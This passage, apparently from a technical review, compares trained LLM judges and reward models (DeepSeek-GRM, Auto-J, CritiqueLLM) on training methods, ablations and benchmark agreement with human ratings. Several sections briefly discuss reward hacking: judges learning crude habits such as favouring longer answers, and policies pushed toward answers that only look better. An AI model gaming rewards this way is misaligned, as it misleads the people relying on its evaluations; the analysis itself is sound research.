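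DeepSeek-GRM's reward depends only on which answer scores highest. Scores of 9, 7 and 2 would also have earned +1, even though they put the runny egg ahead of C, and so would 6, 5 and 5, or 10, 1 and 1. By contrast, a scalar model trained on the Bradley–Terry loss learns from the size of the gap between two answers' scores, since a wider gap means more confidence. An 8 from DeepSeek-GRM for one question also needn't mean the same quality as an 8 for another.

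The model also learns nothing from a question once the critiques in a group are all right or all wrong, because their rewards are then equal. The questions it does learn from, where some critiques are right and others wrong, are much like those the filter was meant to select in the first stage.

### No reward for format

DeepSeek-R1, the company's reasoning model from January 2025, was trained partly with a format reward, a bonus for laying out its output in the required way. Liu and colleagues left this out for DeepSeek-GRM and relied on a stronger KL penalty to preserve the format. In GRPO the penalty is part of the objective that training maximizes:

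average of min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A ) − β · KL(π ‖ π_start)

The average is over the tokens of all the critiques in a group. A is the critique's advantage, and ρ is the token's current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote the critique. Clipping ρ to between 1 − ε and 1 + ε keeps each change to the model small. The last term is the KL penalty, where π_start is now the model from the fine-tuning stage.

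The fine-tuned model already writes criteria, analysis and scores in the right order, and the KL penalty helps preserve this by keeping the trained model close to it. The penalty also discourages other kinds of drift, such as critiques that shrink to a single line or favour one kind of answer, whereas a format reward would protect only the layout.

For the 27-billion-parameter model, Liu and colleagues set β to 0.08. With lower values, the model's performance collapsed on some subsets of the test questions. They don't identify the cause, but one possible explanation is that the reward can reinforce crude habits. A judge that picks between two answers at random earns +1 about half the time, whatever it writes. If a habit such as preferring the longer answer raises that to 60% on most of the training data, the average reward goes up, while performance may steadily worsen on questions where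 the habit fails. The stronger penalty from a higher β makes such habits harder to learn.

The right strength seems to depend on the model. Liu and colleagues used a coefficient of 0.002 for their 16-billion-parameter version, forty times smaller. Anyone applying the method to another base model would have to search for the value again and check each type of question separately, because the overall average can be good even when performance on one type collapses.

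### The data, and what each part contributed

The main DeepSeek-GRM model is based on Gemma-2-27B, so the best-known version of a DeepSeek reward model is a fine-tuned Google model. The training data has three parts:

| Stage | Data | Items |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | General instructions | about 1,070,000 |
| Fine-tuning | Sampled critiques that passed the filters | 186,000 |
| Reinforcement learning | Questions and answers with labels | 237,000 |

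About 85% of the fine-tuning data is general instructions unrelated to judging. Even so, the sampled critiques outnumber Auto-J's 4,396 distinct judgments by more than forty to one. Because DeepSeek-GRM had far more data and a base model twice the size, it is hard to attribute any advantage over Auto-J to its method.

Liu and colleagues tested the parts of their recipe by removing them one at a time. The figures below are averages over their reward-model benchmarks:

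| | Before reinforcement learning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Without sampled critiques | 66.1 | 68.7 |
| With sampled critiques | 68.8 | 69.9 |

Reinforcement learning added 2.6 points to a model fine-tuned only on general instructions, almost exactly as much as training on DeepSeek-V2.5's critiques did. Doing both helped only a little more than either alone. A team with preference labels but no strong teacher model could apparently get most of the benefit from reinforcement learning alone.

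When Liu and colleagues removed the principle-writing step, the full model's average also fell, from 69.9 to 67.5. In the fine-tuning stage, the average was 68.8 with both kinds of critique, 68.0 without the hinted ones and 67.4 without the unhinted ones. They suspect that the shortcuts explain why leaving out the unhinted critiques hurt more. Removing the general instructions lowered the average most, to 63.3. A judge has to understand a request before it can criticize the answer, and training it to judge evidently doesn't teach it to follow instructions well enough.

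Differences of less than a point are weak evidence, because repeating the training with the same recipe could easily change a score by that much. The gains from principles and from reinforcement learning without a teacher are larger, so they are more convincing.

### Lending the principles to GPT-4o

Liu and colleagues also tested GPT-4o on Chat Hard with principles written by DeepSeek-GRM, a much smaller model. GPT-4o scored 78.1, compared with 75.9 with its own principles and 77.8 with the filtered ones. DeepSeek-GRM's principles were therefore at least as useful to GPT-4o as GPT-4o's own, even though nobody had used the correct verdicts to select them.

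DeepSeek-GRM's principles helped a different model, which suggests that they contain real information about what matters in an answer. There would be no reason to expect this if DeepSeek-GRM wrote them only to satisfy the format and then ignored them. The result is therefore relevant to interpretability as well as accuracy.

This evidence is modest, however, because the gain over GPT-4o's own principles is ten pairs out of 456. DeepSeek-GRM also reads the answers before it writes its principles, so it may already favor one answer and write a criterion that only that answer meets. GPT-4o would then reproduce DeepSeek-GRM's verdict by applying that criterion. A cleaner test would have DeepSeek-GRM write the principles from the question alone. Liu and colleagues warn that generated principles can be unfaithful, so the scores may not depend on the listed criteria even when those criteria are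 sensible.

The principles also vary between samples. One critique of the egg answers might give most weight to cooking time and another to food safety. Liu and colleagues make use of this variation by adding up the scores from several samples, using a second model to filter out weak critiques.

### Preference labels in place of a teacher's wording

Training by imitation penalized Auto-J and CritiqueLLM for any wording that GPT-4 wouldn't have used, even if it was better. DeepSeek-GRM also starts by imitating a teacher, DeepSeek-V2.5, but its second stage of training has no target text. The model can then drop any of its teacher's habits if other wording leads to the right verdict more often. It can also learn to correctly judge questions that DeepSeek-V2.5 got wrong when it had no hint, which it couldn't learn by imitation alone.

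This makes the model depend on the labels instead of a teacher. Liu and colleagues took most of their labelled questions from public preference datasets, and people wrote only some of those labels. The ratings in UltraFeedback came from GPT-4, although Liu and colleagues relabelled part of that set because of quality problems. Another source is MATH, a collection of competition problems whose answers can be checked by a rule. DeepSeek-GRM never had to copy GPT-4's critiques, but where GPT-4 supplied the label, the model was rewarded for agreeing with it and could therefore pick up any favouritism in those labels.

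The labels also contain very little information. Auto-J could learn from GPT-4's critique that the France plan was a day short and had no budget. A preference label shows only which answer was better, so DeepSeek-GRM has to discover a reason through trial and error. If it gives a bad reason for the right choice, training makes every token of that reason more probable. Over thousands of questions, this effect should roughly cancel out for reasons unrelated to the verdict, since they appear in right and wrong critiques alike. It won't cancel out for false reasons that tend to accompany the right verdict, or for real insight that the model doesn't write down.

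### Later attempts to reward the reasons

*ConsistRM* (2026) describes DeepSeek-GRM as part of a generative approach that inspired later research. Several projects from 2026 keep DeepSeek-GRM's basic design but change what the training rewards.

*Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) argues that a judge must do more than write out its criteria. Its model, STEP-GRM, proposes a rubric and then decides which of two answers is better, much as DeepSeek-GRM writes principles before scoring. STEP-GRM differs in its teacher, which is the same model with access to a rubric that experts wrote for the question. Each criterion in that rubric is labelled with the answer it favours when considered alone. The teacher checks every criterion against the two answers and combines the results into a verdict. The judge learns from the teacher without seeing the experts' rubric.

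This resembles hinted sampling, but with a much better hint. A teacher given only the label "Response 2 is best" has to make up the reasons, whereas the information that Response 2 wins on accuracy and loses on brevity is already most of a critique. The teacher could still take a shortcut by counting the labels without checking them. The method also requires paying experts to write the rubrics, while ordinary preference labels are already plentiful.

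*EnGRICH* (2026) scores the critique itself. A model reads the question and both answers and lists one to five decisive points that a good critique should address, each with evidence that can be checked against the text. A separate verifier, whose weights don't change during training, then labels how the critique deals with each point. The critique's final choice is removed first, so the verifier can't give credit just for the right verdict. A program turns the labels into a number called Keypoint-F1. The judge can also receive its earlier critique with these diagnoses and write a revised one. For the critique that prefers A because cold water makes eggs nutritious, DeepSeek-GRM's rule gives +1, while a check of this kind should find that the critique missed the cooking time. The method depends on two more models, and if the list of points is wrong, the judge learns to make the wrong points.

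*ConsistRM*, by contrast, uses no preference labels. It trains a judge on the consistency of its own outputs, on the assumption that verdicts which recur across several attempts are more likely to be right. This removes the cost of labelling and any bias in the labels. But a judge that always prefers the longer answer is also consistent, and without labels nothing in the training signal corrects that bias.

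## Tests against human ratings, on familiar and unfamiliar data

Auto-J and CritiqueLLM were meant to stand in for human raters, so their developers compared the models' verdicts with people's. Most of the scores date from 2023 and 2024, when GPT-4 and ChatGPT were the standard comparisons. Newer models have long since surpassed both, but the scores are still useful for seeing how much less a judge agrees with people on data unlike its training data.

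### Agreement that survives a swap

Li and colleagues ran every comparison twice, once in each order, and counted an agreement only when both verdicts matched the human label, so that a judge couldn't gain by favouring one position. For example, if people preferred a five-day plan for France to a four-day one, a judge that picked the five-day plan only when it came first would get no credit for that pair.

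Auto-J's own test has 1,392 pairs, 24 for each of its 58 scenarios. People preferred the first answer in 520 pairs and the second in 499, and called the other 373 ties. Under the swap rule, a judge that always picks the answer shown first would score 0%, one that guesses at random among the three verdicts about 11% (a third of a third), and one that always declares a tie 27%. A score of 55% is therefore better than it looks. *J4R* (2025), a paper on a later trained judge, uses the same kind of rule, so its figures for one benchmark differ from those the benchmark's creators obtained with a fixed order.

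Auto-J's verdicts matched people's on 54.8% of the pairs, compared with 61.9% for GPT-4, 45.9% for LLaMA-2-70B and 42.7% for ChatGPT. LLaMA-2-13B-chat, the model that Auto-J was trained from, scored 29.0%, barely more than it would have by declaring a tie every time. Auto-J almost matched GPT-4 on general communication (58.0% against 58.3%) but was far behind on exam questions (38.9% against 51.4%), where judging often requires working out the right answer.

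Much of Auto-J's lead over ChatGPT comes from giving the same verdict when the two answers are swapped. Auto-J did so for 83.4% of the pairs and ChatGPT for 62.5%. When their verdicts were consistent, Auto-J agreed with the human ratings about 66% of the time and ChatGPT about 68% (agreement divided by consistency). This suggests that training improved Auto-J's ability to ignore the order of the answers more than its ability to find their flaws. It doesn't show that ChatGPT is the better judge, because the pairs on which ChatGPT was consistent were probably easier.

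This was also familiar ground, since the test pairs came largely from the same sources as the training pairs.

### Correlation per answer and per system

Scores for single answers need a different measure. Pearson's correlation, r, is 1 when two sets of scores rise and fall together along a straight line, 0 when they have no linear relation, and −1 when one falls as the other rises. Ke and colleagues calculated it in two ways:

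per answer = average over questions of r(judge's scores, human scores)

per system = r(judge's average for each model, human average for each model)

The first measure correlates the scores of different models' answers to each question with human ratings, then averages the correlations over all the questions. The second averages each model's scores over the whole test before correlating them with the human ratings.

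The two can be very far apart. In this invented example, three models answer four questions, and people give the models 8, 6 and 4 every time:

| | Strong model | Middling model | Weak model | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge, question 1 | 8 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Judge, question 2 | 8 | 4 | 6 | 0.5 |
| Judge, question 3 | 6 | 8 | 4 | 0.5 |
| Judge, question 4 | 4 | 6 | 8 | −1 |
| Judge's average | 6.5 | 6 | 5.5 | 1 |

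The per-answer correlation is the mean of the first four values, 0.25. The per-system correlation is 1, because the judge's mistakes largely cancel out and leave the averages in the right order. Averaging removes errors that affect all models alike, but it wouldn't remove a steady bias towards one model.

The per-system figure is useful for ranking chatbots on a leaderboard but much less so for evaluating a reward model. GRPO compares scores within a group of answers to the same prompt, so a judge with the scores above would push the policy in the wrong direction on question 4, however good its averages. The per-answer figure is closer to what training needs, but it may still overstate how well the judge would do in training, since answers sampled from a single policy are usually more alike than answers from different models.

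### CritiqueLLM on AlignBench

Ke and colleagues tested the 6-billion-parameter CritiqueLLM on AlignBench, with human scores for eight models' answers, 3,200 in all. These are the Pearson correlations:

| Judge | Per answer, with reference | Per answer, without | Per system, with reference | Per system, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.629 | 0.523 | 0.995 | 0.997 |
| CritiqueLLM | 0.555 | 0.366 | 0.995 | 0.954 |
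| Mixtral-8x7B | 0.474 | 0.302 | 0.972 | 0.863 |
| ChatGPT | 0.443 | 0.292 | 0.955 | 0.778 |
| ChatGLM3-6B | 0.223 | 0.159 | 0.790 | 0.544 |

CritiqueLLM was trained from ChatGLM3-6B, and the training more than doubled the model's per-answer correlation. Mixtral, an open model not specially trained to judge, came closer than one might expect.

Ke and colleagues correctly describe CritiqueLLM as comparable to GPT-4 at the system level, but this is an easy test. It ranks only eight systems, and with references ChatGPT reaches a system-level correlation of 0.955 even though its per-answer correlation is only 0.443. Without references, CritiqueLLM's per-answer correlation falls by 0.19 and GPT-4's by 0.11. The larger drop is consistent with a small model learning to imitate reference-based criticism without knowing the relevant facts. But Mixtral's correlation falls by 0.17 with no such training,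 so the cause may simply be that weaker models know less.

Auto-J's average ratings of 53 open models had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the AlpacaEval leaderboard. GPT-4, Auto-J's teacher, produced that ranking, so the correlation does not measure agreement with people.

### A test from outside the training data

CritiqueLLM's training data included Auto-J's training examples, though not its test pairs, so Auto-J's test was familiar to both judges. LLMEval, a collection of human-labelled comparisons covering 17 types of query, was not. Ke and colleagues chose it to measure generalization because its tasks and data don't resemble their training set. They used the swap rule on both tests:

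| Judge | Auto-J's test | LLMEval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 62.3% | 51.0% |
| CritiqueLLM | 50.9% | 50.7% |
| Bilingual Auto-J (6B) | 49.4% | 27.6% |
| ChatGPT | 42.7% | 40.1% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 35.2% | 48.0% |
| JudgeLM-13B | 35.1% | 44.8% |

The bilingual Auto-J loses 22 points on LLMEval, while Mixtral gains 13 and JudgeLM, another judge trained on GPT-4's verdicts, gains almost 10, so the drop can't simply be due to LLMEval being harder. Auto-J's high score on familiar data apparently depended a good deal on that familiarity. Language may explain part of the drop, because LLMEval comes from a Chinese evaluation project and the bilingual model's Chinese training data was translated. The model also did badly on AlignBench, which is Chinese, with a per-answer correlation of 0.044. The result is therefore strong evidence against the bilingual model but weaker evidence against the 13-billion-parameter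 English one, which Ke and colleagues didn't test.

CritiqueLLM maintains its performance on LLMEval and nearly matches GPT-4, which is the best sign of generalization in either project. I wouldn't call the two tied, though, because LLMEval doesn't seem to separate good judges from mediocre ones. Mixtral is only three points behind both, and with 1,530 pairs, sampling error alone is about two and a half points either way. On AlignBench comparisons without references, GPT-4 leads CritiqueLLM by 70.3% to 58.8%.

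### Independent tests of Auto-J

Huang, Qu and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation*, ran the English Auto-J and three other trained judges on each other's tests. Auto-J generalized fairly well on ordinary comparisons. It scored 72.2% on the test built for PandaLM, another trained judge, compared with 69.0% for PandaLM itself and 75.8% for GPT-4. On its own test, Auto-J scored 53.6% and GPT-4 scored 56.9%. Ke and colleagues had measured 62.3% for the same version of GPT-4 on the same pairs, so the prompt wording or another detail of the set-up can apparently shift a score by about five points.

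Auto-J's larger failures came when the task changed. Its training data had only first turns, and on conversations with several turns it agreed with people 51.7% of the time, compared with 66.9% for GPT-4. It also did poorly on LLMBar, which tests whether judges notice that an answer hasn't followed the instructions. On LLMBar's natural examples, Auto-J scored 70.0% and GPT-4 93.5%. In the four adversarial sets, where the wrong answer is the more polished or more detailed one, Auto-J scored between 21% and 47% and GPT-4 between 64% and 77%, while random guessing would score 50%. This is a serious weakness in a reward model, because training is likely to push a policy toward answers that look better than they are.

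Huang and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning turns a language model into a "task-specific classifier" that has lost its general ability to follow instructions. As evidence, they report that asking Auto-J to judge one particular aspect, such as factual accuracy, made little difference. This holds for factual errors on a question-answering set, where Auto-J scored 58.3% with the special prompt and 59.6% with the usual one. But on a safety test the special prompt raised its score from 71.8% to 86.9%, so Auto-J had kept some ability to follow instructions.

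They also found that judges with these limits can be useful if GPT-4 handles the cases they are least certain about. They measured how uncertain Auto-J was about its words, compared with the model it was trained from, and sent the least certain half of the cases to GPT-4. Average accuracy over four tests rose from 69.1% to 77.2%, against 78.9% for GPT-4 alone.

*JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) labels answers by correctness rather than human preference. Each of its 350 pairs contains one correct and one incorrect answer to a hard question in knowledge, reasoning, mathematics or coding. GPT-4o wrote both answers, so their style gives little clue to which is correct. With each pair tested in both orders, Auto-J scored 36.6%, GPT-4o 56.6%, DeepSeek-R1 73.1% and OpenAI's o3-mini, at its highest reasoning setting, 80.9%.

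Auto-J's score is below 50%, mostly because it gave inconsistent verdicts on 43.7% of the pairs. It got about 65% of the rest right. Scalar reward models score each answer separately, so they can't be inconsistent in this way. The five that Tan and colleagues tested, including one with only 2 billion parameters, scored between 59% and 64%. These models were newer than Auto-J and trained on different data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of writing critiques. Still, it doesn't support the idea that writing critiques is enough to make a judge generalize.

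### Why trained judges age

A judge is trained on answers from the models available at the time. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when better models arrive. They sorted the models that wrote the answers into a weak, mostly older group and a strong, mostly newer one, and trained judges on pairs of answers from one group or the other. Each pair had one right and one wrong answer, so the labels didn't depend on opinion.

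On olympiad-style mathematics, every judge trained on weak models' answers did worse on strong models' answers. This could be because strong models make subtler mistakes, so Singh and colleagues also trained judges on the strong models' answers. These judges did better on those answers, by up to 7.6 points. The gain was small for judges that only imitated a teacher's explanations, as Auto-J and CritiqueLLM did, and larger for judges that also learned from bad explanations. Nearly all the judges also did worse on questions they hadn't seen in training.

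The underlying model also matters. Tan and colleagues found that a model's accuracy as a judge was close to its accuracy at solving the same problems. GPT-4o, for example, solved 54.6% and judged 56.6% correctly. *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges* (Liu, Liu and Cohan, 2025) ranked 15 models by the quality of their answers and by their skill as judges, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.97 on one set of difficult questions. GPT-4o set the standard for both rankings, so this isn't direct evidence about human preferences. Still, a judge built on a 13-billion-parameter model from 2023 probably can't reliably assess the answers of much stronger models.

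### What later judges reach

Wen, Niu and colleagues (2025), from the Tsinghua and Zhipu group that built CritiqueLLM, have since trained a judge called *IF-CRITIC* for a narrower task, checking whether an answer meets each requirement in its instructions. A separate model first turns the instructions into a checklist. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the training critiques, two other models checked them, and short programs checked length requirements by counting. On four tests of this skill, IF-CRITIC beat o4-mini and Gemini 3 Pro. Distillation can evidently still produce a judge that outperforms much larger models, at least when the task is well defined and the judge is trained for it.

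A distilled judge can do much worse outside its specialty. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026) covers judgments of how AI agents use software tools, and includes Prometheus 2, a judge trained partly on GPT-4's assessments. Prometheus 2's verdicts matched those of six general-purpose models only 42–52% of the time, close to chance, while the six matched each other 70–89% of the time.

*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) compared 42 judges with human raters in eight languages, using benchmarks built by Indian communities. On subjective criteria, the judges agreed with each other as much as the human raters did, but they agreed with the human raters only 58–66% as much as those raters agreed with each other. Most of this gap disappeared on the one criterion with a verifiable answer. Training made judges use a wider range of scores but didn't bring the pattern of those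 scores closer to the human pattern.

*PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) is a more recent test of general models as judges, although the twelve it tested date from 2025 or earlier. People compared 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality. Gemini 2.5 Pro matched 68.8% of their labels, GPT-5 65.6% and DeepSeek-V3 62.3%. Always giving the most common label would match 66.0%, largely because people called 95% of the safety comparisons ties.

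Macro-F1 is a fairer measure here because it gives each of the three verdicts equal weight, however rare. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 49.4, while always choosing the most common label scored 28.3, so the judges were detecting real differences but were far from reproducing human verdicts. These figures can't be compared with Auto-J's 54.8% because the questions, criteria and scoring rules all differ. Mikhailov and colleagues also had the judges write a rationale before each verdict, but this didn't consistently improve agreement with people. The judges were general models following a prompt, so training on critiques might still help.

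## Comparisons with scalar models trained on the same data

Researchers can isolate the effect of writing critiques by training two models from the same base on the same examples, leaving the critiques out for one of them. The model without critiques can be a scalar reward model or a verdict-only judge, which generates only its decision as text. Auto-J, CritiqueLLM and DeepSeek-GRM all report tests of this kind, with different results.

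### Auto-J without its critiques

Li and colleagues trained a verdict-only judge and a scalar reward model on Auto-J's pairs. They measured each model's agreement with human judgments on Auto-J's 1,392 test pairs. They also ran a best-of-32 test. Two small chat models each wrote 32 answers to each of 116 questions, the judge picked one answer per question, and GPT-4 graded the picks out of 10.

| | Agreement with people | Best of 32, LLaMA-2-chat-7B | Best of 32, Vicuna-7B | Correlation with GPT-4's grades |
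|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-J | 54.8% | 8.34 | 7.97 | 0.57 |
| Verdict only | 55.0% | – | – | – |
| Scalar | 54.5% | 8.42 | 7.94 | 0.39 |

The highest and lowest agreement rates differ by about seven pairs out of 1,392, which could easily be chance. Learning to write critiques made no clear difference on this test.

The equal totals may reflect different skills. Auto-J got no credit for the 16.6% of pairs on which it contradicted itself when the responses were swapped, which can't happen to a scalar model. But a scalar model almost never gives two answers exactly the same score. Unless Li and colleagues counted small gaps as ties, it could get almost none of the 27% of pairs that people had called ties right. Its 54.5% overall would then mean it was right on about 74% of the pairs that had a winner.

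Auto-J and a scalar model trained on its own pairs also scored about the same in the best-of-32 test. Auto-J had beaten a public scalar reward model from the Open-Assistant project on this test, 8.34 to 8.25 and 7.97 to 7.66, so its advantage over that model seems to have come mainly from its data. Auto-J gives whole-number ratings from 1 to 10, so some of the 32 answers must tie. Li and colleagues broke ties by choosing the answer with the higher output probability, so the choice didn't always depend on the critique alone.

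Only the correlation with GPT-4's grades clearly favours Auto-J, and that comparison is not quite fair. Auto-J was also trained on 960 single answers with GPT-4's ratings, while the scalar model was trained only on pairs. The correlation also pools answers to different questions, but the Bradley–Terry loss compares only answers to the same question. A scalar model could therefore score every answer about boiled eggs around 5 and every plan for France around −2 without penalty. That would lower the pooled correlation but wouldn't affect best-of-32, where all candidates answer the same question. Auto-J's higher correlation makes it a better substitute for GPT-4's grades, but not necessarily better at choosing between answers.

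### CritiqueLLM without its explanations

Ke and colleagues removed the explanations from CritiqueLLM's training data and kept the scores and verdicts. On AlignBench, the resulting model did worse in all four settings:

| | With explanations | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Single answers, with reference (correlation per answer) | 0.555 | 0.509 |
| Single answers, no reference (correlation per answer) | 0.366 | 0.332 |
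| Pairs, with reference (agreement) | 70.6% | 60.2% |
| Pairs, no reference (agreement) | 58.8% | 51.6% |

The largest drop is about 166 pairs out of 1,600, far too many to be chance. Ke and colleagues compare the explanations to chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model works through a problem in writing before it answers. The experiment shows that explanations help a judge that generates text, but it doesn't show that such a judge beats a scalar one, because they didn't train a scalar model.

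Explanations helped CritiqueLLM but not Auto-J, probably in part because of the training labels. Auto-J's pairs include only verdicts that matched a human vote, so even the verdict-only judge learned from fairly reliable labels. CritiqueLLM's verdicts were not checked against human votes. They summarized GPT-4's comparison of the answers with a reference, and much of the useful information, such as a missing day or the wrong kind of train, was in the explanation. CritiqueLLM also seems sensitive to unreliable labels. When Ke and colleagues kept the pairs on which GPT-4's two verdicts conflicted, agreement fell to 66.1% with a reference and 57.4% without one.

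The test questions also differ. AlignBench includes mathematics, logic and professional knowledge, where it helps to work through an answer before judging it. Many of Auto-J's 58 scenarios are kinds of writing or conversation, where this is less necessary. The drop was also larger when the judge had a reference answer, perhaps because writing a critique lets it compare the two answers point by point.

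The two judges that Li and colleagues compared also differed in their training tasks. The verdict-only judge learned only to compare pairs of answers, while Auto-J also learned to grade single answers. If the extra task made Auto-J less accurate, it could have hidden a small benefit from the critiques. Ke and colleagues trained both versions of CritiqueLLM on the same tasks, so their experiment better isolates the effect of explanations.

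### Matched comparisons from 2026

More recent experiments mostly find that writing before judging improves accuracy. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RRC*, trained a scalar and a generative reward model from the same 3-billion-parameter Llama model on the same preference data, which included rationales from human annotators. The generative model was clearly better at picking the better answer on JudgeBench and on RM-Bench, which tests whether a judge notices small differences in content and resists differences in style. (Most of this advantage disappeared when they used the models to train policies.)

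*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) compared judges of creative writing at five sizes, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. At every size, judges that reasoned before giving a verdict were more accurate than judges that gave only a verdict. But the reasoning judges were trained with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, while the others were trained to imitate the correct verdict, so reinforcement learning may account for some of the difference. The labels came from a larger verdict-only model, which agreed with votes by Reddit users on 79% of story pairs.

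Raychev and colleagues also compared ways of training the 4-billion-parameter judge's reasoning. The judge was right 60.0% of the time before training. Imitating a larger model's reasoning raised this to 64.7%, while reinforcement learning with GRPO raised it to 83.2%. Auto-J and CritiqueLLM learned only by imitation, so they may have gained much less from their critiques than they would have with reinforcement learning.

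In *Fast-Slow Thinking RM*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a single 8-billion-parameter model that can either give its verdict as the first token (fast mode) or reason first (slow mode). Slow mode outscored fast mode by 91.9 to 87.5 on RewardBench, 88.2 to 80.3 on RM-Bench and 72.4 to 65.1 on JudgeBench. Here too, only the slow mode had reinforcement learning of its own. The fast mode also isn't quite a scalar model, because its verdict comes from token probabilities.

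Research on *value models*, which predict how much reward an unfinished answer will earn, provides related evidence on generalization. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) compared a generative value model, which writes out its reasoning, with one that outputs only a number. The generative model's squared error was modestly lower on problems like those in training and more than 50% lower on harder competition problems from AIME 2024. This is consistent with written reasoning helping most on unfamiliar material, although predicting success in mathematics is a narrower task than judging answers to any question.

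### DeepSeek-GRM against four baselines

Liu and colleagues also trained a standard Bradley–Terry scalar model, a pairwise scalar model, a semi-scalar model and a generative pairwise judge from Gemma-2-27B, the base model of DeepSeek-GRM.

"Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling", the DeepSeek-GRM paper, compares the models on four tests. RewardBench covers chat, safety and reasoning. PPE Preference contains choices made by members of the public, and PPE Correctness contains verifiable tasks. RMB covers helpfulness and harmlessness. The overall score is the unweighted average of the four scores.

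| | RewardBench | PPE Preference | PPE Correctness | RMB | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry scalar | 81.7 | 68.3 | 66.7 | 57.9 | 68.6 |
| Pairwise scalar | 87.1 | 65.8 | 64.8 | 58.2 | 69.0 |
| Semi-scalar | 82.0 | 67.1 | 62.4 | 63.4 | 68.7 |
| Generative pairwise | 83.4 | 64.2 | 58.8 | 64.8 | 67.8 |
| DeepSeek-GRM | 86.0 | 64.7 | 59.8 | 69.0 | 69.9 |

DeepSeek-GRM leads the scalar and semi-scalar models by about one point. Writing critiques alone can't explain this lead, because the generative pairwise judge also writes them and went through the same two training stages, but came last. Without its principles, DeepSeek-GRM scores 67.5, below all three scalar and semi-scalar models. Its largest drop is on RewardBench, from 86.0 to 82.0.

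The lead also depends on how DeepSeek-GRM generates its text. The 69.9 comes from greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at every step. When Liu and colleagues sampled the critiques with some randomness, as voting requires, DeepSeek-GRM scored 67.9 with a single critique, compared with 68.5 for the semi-scalar model under the same conditions. Voting over several critiques raises DeepSeek-GRM's score above 69.9 but requires more computation.

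The training data wasn't exactly the same, either. The scalar models were trained on the preference pairs from DeepSeek-GRM's reinforcement learning stage, while DeepSeek-GRM was also trained on fine-tuning data that included general instructions. Those instructions raised its score by several times its lead over the scalar models, so a one-point advantage could come from the additional training rather than the critiques.

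### Code and harmlessness

The overall scores are close, but the models have very different strengths:

| | Bradley–Terry scalar | Semi-scalar | Generative pairwise | DeepSeek-GRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code (MBPP-Plus) | 68.8 | 59.0 | 50.2 | 50.1 |
| Mathematics (MATH) | 73.2 | 68.8 | 68.0 | 68.8 |
| Following exact instructions (IFEval) | 66.0 | 62.0 | 56.8 | 59.8 |
| Helpfulness, best of N | 64.0 | 64.7 | 55.8 | 62.3 |
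| Harmlessness, pairs | 51.0 | 66.1 | 73.9 | 76.1 |
| Harmlessness, best of N | 33.6 | 41.7 | 50.8 | 57.0 |

The Bradley–Terry model scores 66.7 on verifiable tasks overall, compared with 59.8 for DeepSeek-GRM. The gap is widest for code, where DeepSeek-GRM did no better than chance at choosing between two programs. Liu and colleagues suggest that scalar models pick up hidden features of the answers, while a generative model needs strong reasoning to examine them properly. For example, a scalar model might learn what buggy code tends to look like without being able to say what the bug is. A generative model that can't find the bug may write a confident critique of something else.

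On harmlessness, the Bradley–Terry model performs close to chance on pairs. On the best-of-N questions, where a judge must pick the best of several answers, it is right only a third of the time, compared with 57.0% for DeepSeek-GRM. The preference data may be the reason. If most of it rewards helpfulness, a scalar model can learn to prefer a full answer to a refusal, even when the question asks for something dangerous. DeepSeek-GRM can write "safety" as a principle and apply what it learned about harm elsewhere in its training. This explanation is an inference, but it is consistent with the semi-scalar model's results falling between the other two.

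DeepSeek-GRM's overall lead comes entirely from these harmlessness questions. If RMB included only its helpfulness questions, the overall scores would be about 72.5 for the Bradley–Terry model, 72.3 for the pairwise scalar model, 71.1 for the semi-scalar model and 70.5 for DeepSeek-GRM. Harmlessness matters a great deal in a chat assistant, so there is good reason to count it, but a developer who trains a separate safety model or mainly wants better code would not rank DeepSeek-GRM first on these results.

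Liu and colleagues conclude that DeepSeek-GRM is less biased across domains than scalar models. This fairly describes its harmlessness scores, but chance-level performance on code is also a severe weakness.

Two smaller experiments are more favourable to DeepSeek-GRM. ReaLMistake tests whether a judge can detect errors in a single answer. The score is the chance that a correct answer is rated above a faulty one, and DeepSeek-GRM scored 72.2 to the Bradley–Terry model's 69.3. In the other experiment, Liu and colleagues retrained DeepSeek-GRM without the mathematics problems from MATH. Its RewardBench score fell from 86.0 to 83.0, with the biggest drop in Chat Hard, from 78.3 to 70.4. Training on mathematics had apparently improved its judgment of difficult chat answers. They didn't repeat this with a scalar model, so the benefit may not be specific to critiques.

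### A mix-up in the RewardBench scores

Liu and colleagues also break RewardBench down into four parts. Each model's total should be the average of its parts, but for the two scalar models, the averages match each other's totals:

| | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average | Reported total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry scalar | 96.7 | 86.2 | 75.7 | 89.8 | 87.1 | 81.7 |
| Pairwise scalar | 95.5 | 86.8 | 52.3 | 92.0 | 81.7 | 87.1 |

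Either the overall scores or the component scores are in the wrong rows. If the overall scores are misplaced, the Bradley–Terry model's rises from 68.6 to 70.0, about level with DeepSeek-GRM's 69.9, and the pairwise scalar model's falls to 67.6. If the component scores are misplaced, the overall scores are correct.

The safety scores suggest that the parts are in the wrong rows. The semi-scalar model has the same kind of scalar head as the Bradley–Terry model, trained on the same pairs. It scored 56.2 on safety when Liu and colleagues averaged eight samples, much closer to 52.3 than to 75.7. The Bradley–Terry model also did slightly worse than the pairwise scalar model on RMB's harmlessness questions, so a 23-point lead on safety would be surprising. The 68.6 is therefore probably right, but this evidence is circumstantial.

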